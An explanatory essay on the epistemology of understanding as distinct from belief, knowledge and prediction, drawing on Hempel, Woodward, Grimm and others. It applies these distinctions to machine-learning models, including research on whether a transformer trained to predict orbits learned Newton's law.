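# Understanding as distinct from believing or predicting, and what it takes to understand a machine-learning model

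## Understanding, belief, knowledge and prediction: the basic distinctions

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related concepts, a person understands something when they see why it happened or how it works. Understanding differs from holding true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot while understanding very little. Understanding also differs from being able to predict. A sailor with a printed tide table can predict the times of high water for the next year without knowing what causes the tides.

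Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what the student and the sailor lack. The argument now also matters outside philosophy, because engineers build machine-learning models, computer programs that learn from examples, and often cannot explain in any detail why a model produces its outputs.

### Belief, knowledge and prediction

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. People do this on a hunch or by mistake, so belief alone is no great achievement. Knowledge asks for more. On the traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, a person S knows that p if and only if

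1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S has justification for believing that p.

Someone who guesses correctly that it is snowing in Oslo has a true belief but doesn't know that it is snowing. If they had just phoned a friend there, their belief would also be justified, and on this analysis they would know. The truth condition makes knowledge factive, meaning nobody can know a falsehood.

Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) refuted the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief with cases in which a justified belief is true only by coincidence. In one of them, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true, but only because Smith himself gets the job and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Some epistemologists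 have since abandoned the idea that knowledge can be analyzed at all. Philosophers separately dispute whether this kind of coincidence also rules out understanding.

Prediction is a performance rather than a state of mind, and it doesn't require belief. A falling barometer can predict a storm without believing anything. Petri Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, treats prediction as one of several criteria for understanding. Other things being equal, a person understands an object better if they can predict its behaviour more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. But someone may be able to predict how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words, let alone explain the behaviour.

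### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

"Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" means little more than that she knows it. Grimm (2009) points out in *Understanding* that the word "understands" adds at most a hedge, an openness to correction. Philosophers mostly set aside this propositional understanding and focus on two other kinds. Understanding-why is understanding why a particular thing is so, such as why a house burned down. Objectual understanding is understanding a subject matter or system as a whole, such as an engine or the New York subway.

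An example from Grimm suggests that understanding-why is more than knowing a sentence with "because" in it. A woman in a café knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills. Someone who missed it hears from a reliable witness that the coffee spilled because of the knock, and so comes to know this. They could know this and still have no idea whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. In practice, nearly any adult could answer both questions immediately. Grimm claims only that the answers take some mental work beyond accepting what the witness said, and that understanding-why includes having those answers.

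Many philosophers deny that understanding is separate from knowledge. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls them reductionists. On their view, understanding why one's eyes are watering is the same as knowing that they are watering because one is chopping onions. Aristotle held a view of this kind, and it has been the dominant one in the philosophy of science. Anti-reductionists argue partly from language. French distinguishes *savoir* from *comprendre*, German distinguishes *wissen* from *verstehen*, and Russian and Hebrew make a similar distinction. Hannon finds this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, since languages also have synonyms. The two camps are closer than they sound. Grimm himself counts understanding as a kind of knowledge and denies only that its object is a single proposition.

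Some philosophers also argue that understanding does not require belief. Hannon relates a case from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in which an investigator called Richard works out that failed O-rings (seals) destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A cover-up then exposes him to so much contrary evidence that his confidence in this explanation drops to about 30 per cent, though he keeps a detailed model of how O-ring failure would cause the explosion. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard still understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon doubts it, because Richard, if asked, would name the wrong cause or admit that he did not understand. A milder position, which Hannon attributes to Catherine Elgin and Finnur Dellsén, replaces belief with acceptance. On this view, a person who understands must be willing to use the explanation as a premise, but need not feel it to be true. This position fits scientific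 practice fairly well, since scientists constantly reason from models they know to be false in places.

Objectual understanding makes it easier to see what knowledge of separate facts leaves out. When people say that someone knows a lot about Congress but doesn't really know Congress, Grimm takes them to mean that the person doesn't grasp how its parts affect one another. On this account, the object of understanding is a structure whose parts can vary. The coffee case is a small example, because understanding it requires seeing what the difference between spilling and not spilling depends on. A dependence relation is one in which one thing makes a difference to another. Causation is the main kind, but Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, adds part-whole, logical and mathematical relations, and defines understanding as systematic knowledge of a whole network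 of them.

The two kinds of understanding are still different. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither reduces to the other. For example, someone could understand why the global temperature has risen in recent decades but have only a limited understanding of the climate.

### Degrees of understanding

"She understands engines" is an outright attribution, which is either true or false, while "She understands engines better than he does" is a comparison. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding attributions*, treats the two as separate problems for any theory, and the order in which a theory addresses them matters. A theory can first set a minimum for understanding and then describe improvements on it. It can also start from the top, as Kelp does in *Understanding Phenomena*, where maximal understanding of a phenomenon is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge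 of it, and everyone else has some approximation to that.

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, treats understanding itself as a matter of degree. To understand a subject through a theory, a person must be committed enough to the theory to use it. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how good her reasons are for being committed to it. How much of each she needs to count as understanding the subject outright depends on the context. In a classroom, a firm grasp of a simple model matters more than the model's accuracy, while the reverse is true for projections of regional climate.

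A weakness of Baumberger's account is that it has no general rule for weighing a better grasp against a more accurate theory. When one person has the first and another has the second, he judges case by case which of them understands better. Still, the graded approach improves on yes-or-no definitions, because the question of whether anyone understands a given machine-learning model has no useful answer until someone specifies how well and for what purpose.

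### The thing understood and its representation

A good map of Midtown Manhattan lets a person see how the streets and landmarks lie in relation to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to explain a distinction that John Greco drew in 2014 between the object of understanding, here Midtown, and its vehicle, the representation through which she understands it, here the map. Similarly, a driver who glances at a fuel gauge forms a belief about the petrol, not about the needle. A vehicle can also become an object, as when someone studies the map's colours and typefaces, but this takes a deliberate shift of attention.

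Grimm gives two reasons for thinking that the object of understanding is, at least sometimes, itself a representation. First, people can understand Greek mythology or phlogiston theory (a discarded chemical theory of burning), where there is no concrete thing to understand. Second, people describe someone's understanding of a subway system as inaccurate, although the system itself cannot be inaccurate. Greco's distinction answers the second reason, since the inaccuracy can lie in the vehicle, but it does not answer the first. Greco himself later lists maps and models among the things a person can understand.

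Both kinds of understanding occur in science, and having one does not guarantee having the other. Baumberger distinguishes understanding climate change from understanding a climate model. Similarly, a doctor may want to understand a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous, or may want to use the program to understand skin cancer.

### How the concept was lost and recovered

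The Greek word *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, usually appears in English as "knowledge". Since around 1980, several scholars of ancient philosophy have argued that "understanding" is closer. For Plato, someone with *episteme* has a systematic view of things, not just a set of separate truths. For Aristotle, they must grasp the cause of a fact as well as the fact itself. Both philosophers demand much more than everyday use of the word "understanding" does. Plato's full *episteme* seems to require a grasp of the Form of the Good, the highest reality in his system, whereas people today will say they understand why a cup spilled.

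Later epistemologists turned to single propositions, such as "I have two hands", though nobody is sure why. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on understanding mentions ancient scepticism and the European wars of religion, when people urgently needed to tell good claims to knowledge from bad. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, suggests that epistemologists may have got stuck because knowledge proved so difficult to analyse.

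Interest in understanding revived at the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that the achievements of science and art are hard to make sense of as attempts to accumulate knowledge, because they often aim at understanding instead. Linda Zagzebski, who worked on intellectual virtue, thought it one-sided to study only knowledge when an excellent mind pursues other goods too. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding is worth more than its components, whereas knowledge is worth no more than components such as truth and justification.

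### The feeling of understanding

Philosophers of science had a more specific reason to avoid the concept of understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern theory of explanation, held that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from laws and initial conditions. For example, a bar rusted because it was iron, the air was damp, and iron rusts in damp air. Whether the derivation holds does not depend on anyone's state of mind. People then thought of understanding as a feeling, often one of familiarity, and Hempel saw that worthless explanations can produce it. They may end a person's puzzlement without being open to any objective test, as conspiracy theories often do. A correct derivation may also fail to produce the feeling.

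J. D. Trout likewise argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, yet scientists and laypeople use it as a cue to which explanations are correct. For example, physicians once felt that they understood how black bile produced melancholy, although that explanation was wrong.

Henk de Regt conceded most of this complaint. He argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself, just as feeling sure is not the same as knowing, so the complaint applies only to the feeling. But he kept intelligibility, which Hempel wanted to exclude. In *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009), he argues that science cannot reach its aims unless its explanations are intelligible to the people who use them, and that intelligibility varies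 with context. This makes understanding relative to persons, but not a matter of opinion. Michael Friedman had already observed in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological ingredient, belief, and few people consider knowledge subjective for that reason.

De Regt's separation of the feeling of understanding from understanding itself is a problem for anyone who wants understanding to be transparent. Zagzebski holds that it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands. If the feeling and the understanding can each occur without the other, a person's sense of having understood is weak evidence that she has.

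### What a machine-learning model is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Something goes in, such as a photograph or a sentence, and something comes out, such as a label or the next word. A very small model might estimate the price of a flat:

price = *a* × floor area + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* are the parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. It starts with arbitrary values and a collection of examples, here flats with known sale prices. The computer calculates the model's price for each flat, measures how far off it is, and shifts *a* and *b* slightly in the direction that reduces the total error. It repeats these steps, often many times. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the error on the examples, each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the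 gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A neural network is a function of the same general sort, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and one more parameter, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one layer of 100 units between the image and the ten possible answers, has 79,510 parameters, while large language models have billions.

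A function with that many parameters can fit its training examples by effectively memorising them, so builders hold back some examples, the test set, and check the trained model on those. (Baumberger similarly recommends that philosophers use some intuitive judgements to decide how a theory of understanding should weigh its criteria, and different ones to test the theory.) A good score on the test set is evidence that the model predicts well on new examples that resemble the old ones, but not evidence about how it makes those predictions.

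Suppose someone has a printout of all 79,510 of the network's parameters, and enough patience. She has a justified true belief about each parameter and can work out by hand what the network will answer for any image. But if asked why it read a particular 7 as a 1, she can only show the multiplication. She is like the pupil in Grimm's later article who knows from a reliable teacher that force equals mass times acceleration but cannot see how the law works. She also fits Grimm's general point that a person can accept a representation as accurate without seeing how its parts bear on one another.

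She can reply that she is able to answer what-if questions by changing a pixel and calculating again, which the person who merely heard about the coffee might not be able to do. But every answer requires a complete run through the network and doesn't help her predict the next one. Baumberger expects a climate scientist to also have some qualitative idea of how a model's behaviour arises from its components and how it would change if they were different. She can't get this from the printout, because what any one weight contributes depends on the many others around it.

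Knowing a model's numbers can be enough to understand it, if we also know what they represent. In the model of flat prices, *a* is what an extra square metre adds to the estimate and *b* is a fixed starting amount. Someone who knows this and the two values understands that model about as well as anyone could, though she may still have no idea why people pay more for space.

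## Why predicting something is not yet understanding it

Someone can use the model of flat prices to predict a sale and still have no idea why buyers pay more for space. This is awkward for Hempel's theory in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), which treats explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument. The premises state particular facts and at least one general law, and the event follows from them logically, as with the rusting bar. People explain an event when they know it happened and look for the premises, and they predict it when they start with the premises and derive the event before it happens.

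Evangelista Torricelli explained why a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. He proposed that air has weight and that its pressure holds the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the same premises imply that air can hold up only about 2.4 feet of mercury. Torricelli tested this and found that it was correct.

Hempel's symmetry thesis holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, if someone had known the premises in time, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first claim but left the second open. If the second were true, a good enough forecaster would already have all the explanations.

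### The flagpole and the barometer

Suppose the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole is 10 m high. Light travels in straight lines, so the height *h*, the length of the shadow *s* and the sun's angle $\theta$ satisfy

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10 m pole casts a 10 m shadow, because tan 45° = 1. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height and the laws of optics explains why the shadow is that long. Someone who measures the shadow can also derive the pole's height, from true premises and the same laws. This is a good way to find out the height, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that high, which presumably depends on whoever ordered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports the philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

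Salmon also showed that a derivation can fail to explain because its premises are irrelevant. For example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones will not get pregnant. The prediction is reliable, but the pills are not the reason he won't get pregnant.

Hempel considered Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots do not explain it. Hempel replied that the link between the spots and the disease may not be a true law, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. This reply does not help with the flagpole, where nobody doubts the optics. Interestingly, he tests the link by imagining that someone produces the spots artificially.

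Some invented numbers for a barometer show why that is a good test. Over 1,000 days the needle reads low on 200, and storms follow on 180 of those. The other 800 days bring 20 storms. So a storm follows a low reading 90% of the time, while the base rate, the share of all days with a storm, is 20%. Now someone opens the case and forces the needle down on days picked at random. Storms follow on 20% of those days, because the push moves the needle and leaves the air pressure alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

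$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.2$$

where *do* marks a value that someone has set instead of merely observing it.

More records of the undisturbed barometer wouldn't show whether the air pressure determines the reading or the reading determines the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a structure in which B causes both A and C implies the same statistical relations as a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. If A is the reading, B the air pressure and C the storm, then in both structures readings and storms are correlated, and someone who already knows the pressure can't predict storms any better by also knowing the reading. But forcing the needle down would bring on storms only in the chain.

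### Woodward's answer

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this difference in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. An intervention on a factor X sets X from outside, overriding its usual causes, and can affect the outcome Y only through X. Carrying a barometer up a mountain lowers its reading, but this is not an intervention on the reading in Woodward's sense, because storms may be more common at that altitude regardless of the reading.

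This resolves the flagpole case. Sawing 3 m off the pole shortens the shadow to 7 m, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow until only 7 m remain leaves the pole 10 m high. Likewise, if John Jones stopped taking the pills, he would still not get pregnant. The intervention need not be feasible. The Moon's mass helps explain the tides, although no one can change it.

A forecaster may know only which outcomes go with which observations, while someone who understands also knows what would happen if something were changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding quotes a similar idea from Robert Nozick, that understanding locates a thing "in a network of possibility". The entry also describes Jaegwon Kim's complaint that, for Hempel, explaining amounts to rearranging what we already believe. The flagpole example supports Kim's complaint, because someone can arrange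 their beliefs into a faultless deduction that runs opposite to the direction of dependence in the world.

Hempel wanted to define causation in terms that don't already involve it. Woodward's account cannot do this, because an intervention is itself a cause. But people can learn by experiment what depends on what without first having such a definition, so the account seems worth accepting despite this limitation.

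### Understanding without precise prediction

Seismologists cannot predict the day a fault will slip, but they understand quite well why earthquakes happen. As the Earth's plates move, friction holds the rock in place along a fault, and strain builds until the rock gives way. They also know some of what makes earthquakes more likely. Earthquakes in Oklahoma became much more frequent when oil companies pumped large amounts of waste water deep underground, and rarer again after regulators restricted the pumping.

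Stephen Toulmin used evolution to raise a similar objection to the symmetry thesis. No scientist has used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, but many think it explains a great deal. Hempel answered by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out explains neither event. The theory could explain their extinction, but only together with many hypotheses about their surroundings and competitors. Anyone who had the theory and these hypotheses in advance could have predicted the extinction with at least some probability.

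Hempel gave the same kind of answer to Michael Scriven's example of a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Inspectors may know that the fatigue was severe enough to cause the collapse only because the bridge fell. Hempel replied that they could have predicted the collapse if they had known this beforehand. His reply preserves the symmetry thesis as a claim about arguments but not about people, since the inspectors now understand why the bridge fell even though they were never able to predict it.

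Scriven also used the case of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with syphilis, and only in a few of them. Doctors who know a patient has syphilis should still predict that he won't get paresis, but if he does, they explain it by the syphilis. Hempel objected that this is like explaining a lottery win by saying the winner bought a ticket. Both have a point. The syphilis explains why the patient has paresis and his uninfected brother does not, but not why he has it when most other infected people don't.

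If an outcome is truly random, there may be nothing more to understand. A radon atom, for example, has an even chance of decaying within 3.82 days. On Salmon's view, someone who knows the right probabilities and all the relevant factors understands an early decay as well as a late one.

### Could perfect prediction be enough?

A defender of prediction can accept all of this and reply that understanding just takes more prediction. Suppose Ada can predict everything, including the result of every intervention. She knows where the shadow would end if someone sawed the pole, and whether a storm would come if someone pushed the needle. For random processes, she knows the exact probabilities. If asked why something happened, she can check which changes would have made a difference to it. A critic who says she still doesn't understand should be able to name a question she would get wrong. If there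 is no such question, she can lack only the feeling of understanding, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

Galileo's work on projectiles suggests a question to try. Gunners already knew that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees. Hempel quotes a character in Galileo's dialogue who remarks that understanding why this happens is worth far more than learning it from others or from repeated trials. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, the range of a shot at speed *v* and angle $\theta$ is

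$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}\sin 2\theta$$

where *g* is the strength of gravity. The sine is largest at 90°, so the range is largest when $\theta$ is 45°. The formula also implies that shots at 40° and 50° land equally far away, since sin 80° = sin 100°. Galileo derived this too, and thought that perhaps nobody had ever observed it.

Now suppose that Ada's predictions come from an enormous table of shots. She can report that the entries for 40° and 50° agree, but not why. She could learn part of the reason by intervening, since adding air would break the match and show that it depends on the absence of drag. Without air, the match holds at every speed and every strength of gravity, and the rest of the reason is a mathematical fact about the sine function, which no intervention can change. Ada can make her predictions without having worked this out, even though she has all the data she needs to do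 so.

Nobody could hold such a table in their head, so a person who kept predicting new cases correctly would need something like Galileo's formula. Predictive success is therefore evidence of understanding. But a person can also get predictions from a device, as the sailor does from the tide table. The evidence is stronger when the person predicts unaided and when the predictions cover many kinds of cases, including interventions.

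### A network trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has also learned something like Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems of one to ten planets each and represented each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position in these sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position for systems outside the training set. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where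 it is.

Next they fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to give the force between planet and sun, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the others badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its force predictions. On five samples the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance altogether.

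As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times. So the examples were enough for a method that started from the right quantities.

This is good evidence that near-perfect prediction on one task can coexist with failure on a closely related one. An ellipse fitted to past positions is enough to continue an undisturbed orbit, which is all the training rewarded, but it doesn't help predict where a planet would go if something knocked it off course. Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello, which named legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same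 legal moves as the real one.

The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. Each sample was a random draw from the same test set, and a search run on poor predictions can return a different formula for each sample even if the network works the same way on all of them. Also, a planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the orbits. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system among the examples, and a separate run with pairs of bodies of similar mass also failed to yield Newton's law.

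They also tested three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), giving each one 450 positions and 10 forces per system without identifying the forces as such. Most predictions were poor, although all three models could state Newton's law if asked. The trial was small, and newer models have since replaced all three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether AI has moved beyond prediction so far, not whether it can.

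### Replies to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the network received positions. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two. Even after training, the network's internal map of positions was rough, which would make distances, and the forces that depend on them, hard to compute. They concede that the network might store a better map in a form that their method misses.

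They then trained new transformers on the raw coordinates of a single planet, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They tested what the networks had learned with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. With 100 past positions, the probes scored about 0.998 out of a perfect 1 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. With only two, they scored about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

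Basic mechanics suggests why. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position at step *i*, $\mathbf{a}_i$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then for short steps

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The network has to compute the acceleration, which equals the force in this simulation. It can't trace an ellipse instead, because two points are too few. Yet the networks with longer memory predicted orbits better, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked a network that traces ellipses, as Kepler did, over one that computes forces, as Newton did.

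A probe can show that a quantity is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) warns that a probe can extract a quantity that does not affect the forecasts, and that forecasts can depend on one that no linear probe extracts. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and Xhelollari, 2026) likewise found that improving a physical readout does not automatically make long-range predictions more reliable. Conversely, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues that a model that generates a physically wrong video may still have learned the law. So the orbit network, despite its failure on forces, may have contained something Newtonian that a little further training did not bring out.

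One way to settle such questions is to intervene on the network itself. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) does this with models trained only on video of a swinging pendulum. Without friction, a pendulum's energy stays constant, and the researchers found a quantity inside the models that behaved like energy. This alone proved little, because they could also find something like energy in untrained networks with random parameters. But the quantity drifted when the models predicted far ahead, and correcting the drift improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every model of a frictionless pendulum. Random corrections usually made predictions worse. Changing this quantity therefore affected the predictions, whereas moving a barometer's needle does not affect the weather.

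## What grasping adds to believing

Someone who knows Galileo's formula can work out the range of shots that no gunner has fired. Philosophers often say that such a person *grasps* how the range depends on the angle, while someone who has only heard that 45 degrees gives the longest range merely believes it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who rely on the word "grasp" rarely explain it in any detail. They need to say what sort of state or ability grasping is, and what people grasp, which might be propositions, explanations or relations in the world.

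Much of the debate centers on a case that Duncan Pritchard invented. In the version in Emily Sullivan's *Understanding: not know-how* (2018), a man comes home to find his house on fire. The fire marshal tells him that old 9-volt batteries sparked and set fire to the box he kept them in. The man remembers the jolt he got as a child from touching such a battery with his tongue, and he sees that tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire and burned the house down. She believes him, and since he is a reliable source, she knows the cause. But she has no idea how a battery could start a fire, and all the other batteries in the house have been harmless.

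Most philosophers agree that the father understands why the house burned down and that his daughter doesn't, or barely does. They disagree about what she lacks. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, uses the philosopher Jan Faye's labels for the two main answers. On the content view, understanding is knowledge of an explanation, so she needs to know more. On the ability view, it is the skill of constructing explanations, so she needs to acquire that skill.

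### Hills on cognitive control

Alison Hills defends a version of the ability view. She holds that someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, has the relation between p and q under her control. As Sullivan reports, Hills breaks this control down into six abilities:

1. following someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explaining why p in one's own words;
3. concluding from q that p is true, or probably true;
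4. concluding from a similar reason, q′, that a similar result, p′, is true or probably true;
5. giving q as the explanation when told that p;
6. giving q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Let p be "the house burned down" and q be "batteries sparked in a cardboard box". Then q′ might be "batteries sparked in a pile of newspaper". The daughter has the first ability, and she can answer "batteries" if someone asks her what caused this fire. But she could not say whether the newspaper would have burned too, or suggest batteries as the cause of a fire in someone else's garage.

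People can have these abilities to different degrees, and Hills allows that some cases may require others. She also considers the objection that the first two abilities require language, and that a person might understand without it. Sullivan thinks this objection is right. It has little effect on the rest of the list, since a mechanic who can no longer speak can still show that he understands an engine by how he works on it.

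Hills thinks more facts might not be enough for the daughter, because a person can keep adding facts and still lack the good judgement to form new true beliefs from them. In Hills's example, someone reads in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. He then knows all three things but might still be unable to make the connection himself.

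### Grimm and a small causal map

Grimm thinks people grasp a structure like the causal maps psychologists draw, in which points stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. He calls such a map "mobile" because each variable can take different values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a mind that takes in the map properly must be mobile too, able to anticipate how a change in one variable will or won't affect the others.

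A simplified account of hay fever gives a map with four variables. Pollen in the air (*Z*) makes cells in the body release histamine (*S*), and histamine causes a runny nose (*R*) and itchy eyes (*X*):

$$Z \rightarrow S \qquad S \rightarrow R \qquad S \rightarrow X$$

In this example, more of a cause always produces more of its effect, and nothing else matters. Ben has memorised the three arrows as three sentences and believes them. If asked whether histamine affects the eyes, he says yes. Cara grasps the map, so she can also answer questions that none of the three sentences settles by itself.

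| Question about a patient | Cara's answer | How she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Would less pollen help his eyes? | Yes | She follows the change from *Z* through *S* to *X*. |
| His nose is running. Do his eyes probably itch? | Yes | The runny nose is evidence of histamine, which also affects the eyes. |
| A spray dries his nose. Will his eyes stop itching? | No | No arrow leads out of *R*. |
| A drug stops his cells releasing histamine. Does the pollen count still matter? | No | Pollen reaches the nose and eyes only through *S*. |
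| In winter, a cat makes his cells release histamine. What will he notice? | A runny nose and itchy eyes | *S* has the same effects whatever raised it. |

The second and third questions are about the same two symptoms, but in the third someone intervenes, in Woodward's sense, rather than just observing. If Ben has noticed that runny noses and itchy eyes go together, he will get the second question right but may well get the third wrong.

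Ben could memorise the table too. But each of the four variables can be left alone, forced up or forced down, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A map with 20 variables would have about 3.5 billion combinations. Nobody could memorise that many answers, but Cara can work out the ones she needs from the arrows.

Even so, Cara may just know something that Ben doesn't. He may be missing only the rule that when someone sets a variable from outside, the change travels only forwards along the arrows. Hills would reply that Ben could believe this rule and still be unable to apply it.

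Grimm, who counts understanding as a kind of knowledge, compares grasping with knowing a necessary truth. A pupil can accept on a teacher's word that a theorem must be true without seeing that it couldn't be false. Similarly, someone can accept that one thing causes another without seeing how changing the first would change the second. Pritchard objects that we learn about causes from experience, not by rational insight. People did learn from experience that pollen releases histamine. But once Cara has the arrows, she can see without another experiment that drying the nose won't help the eyes, so the comparison holds for that part of her understanding.

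### Seeing what follows without calculating

Physicists understand gases even though no one can trace the effect of every molecule in a balloon. De Regt's account is about the theories they use. By his criterion, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can see its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without working them out exactly.

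De Regt's example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. If someone heats the gas in a sealed container, the molecules move faster. They hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. If someone squeezes the gas into a smaller space at the same temperature, the molecules reach the walls more often, and the pressure rises again. The exact result for the pressure *P* is

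$$P = \tfrac{1}{3}\,n\,m\,\overline{v^2}$$

where *n* is the number of molecules per unit of volume, *m* is the mass of each and $\overline{v^2}$ is the average of their squared speeds. The picture of bouncing molecules even shows why the speed is squared. Doubling it doubles both the push from each hit and the number of hits per second, so the pressure quadruples.

A pupil who has learned only that pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume can also tell whether the pressure will rise or fall, without calculating anything or having heard of molecules. So a few correct qualitative answers don't distinguish her from the physicist, but a wider range of questions does. The physicist can also work out that a light gas will leak through a pinhole faster than a heavy one at the same temperature, because its molecules move faster, while the pupil can't get this from a rule that relates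 only pressure, temperature and volume.

What makes a theory intelligible depends on the skills of the people who use it. Some physicists rely on theories they can visualise, while others do better with theories that are simple or unify many facts. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that a theory can become or stop being intelligible as the context changes.

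According to de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and the explanation is consistent and fits the data. He doesn't require the theory to be true. In *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015), he describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. Prediction alone still isn't enough, because it has to come from using a theory. A sailor with a tide table isn't using one, and neither is Ada when she looks up a shot.

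De Regt's account still has trouble with the flagpole, since an intelligible theory of light lets a person infer the pole's height from its shadow. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article reports that de Regt accepts that shadows explain heights in some contexts, but this is a serious weakness in the account. The reviewer also worries that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, could meet de Regt's conditions. Both problems arise because de Regt focuses on how well people can use a theory and gives little weight to whether it describes what depends on what. Grimm's account avoids the first problem, since an arrow from the shadow to the pole would be a mistake.

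### Wilkenfeld on representations

Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2013 that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. Unlike de Regt and Dieks, he doesn't require the person to have a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who understands something must be able to modify her representation of it so that it supports useful inferences in situations that matter in the context. This includes correcting small mistakes in the representation and using it to judge similar cases.

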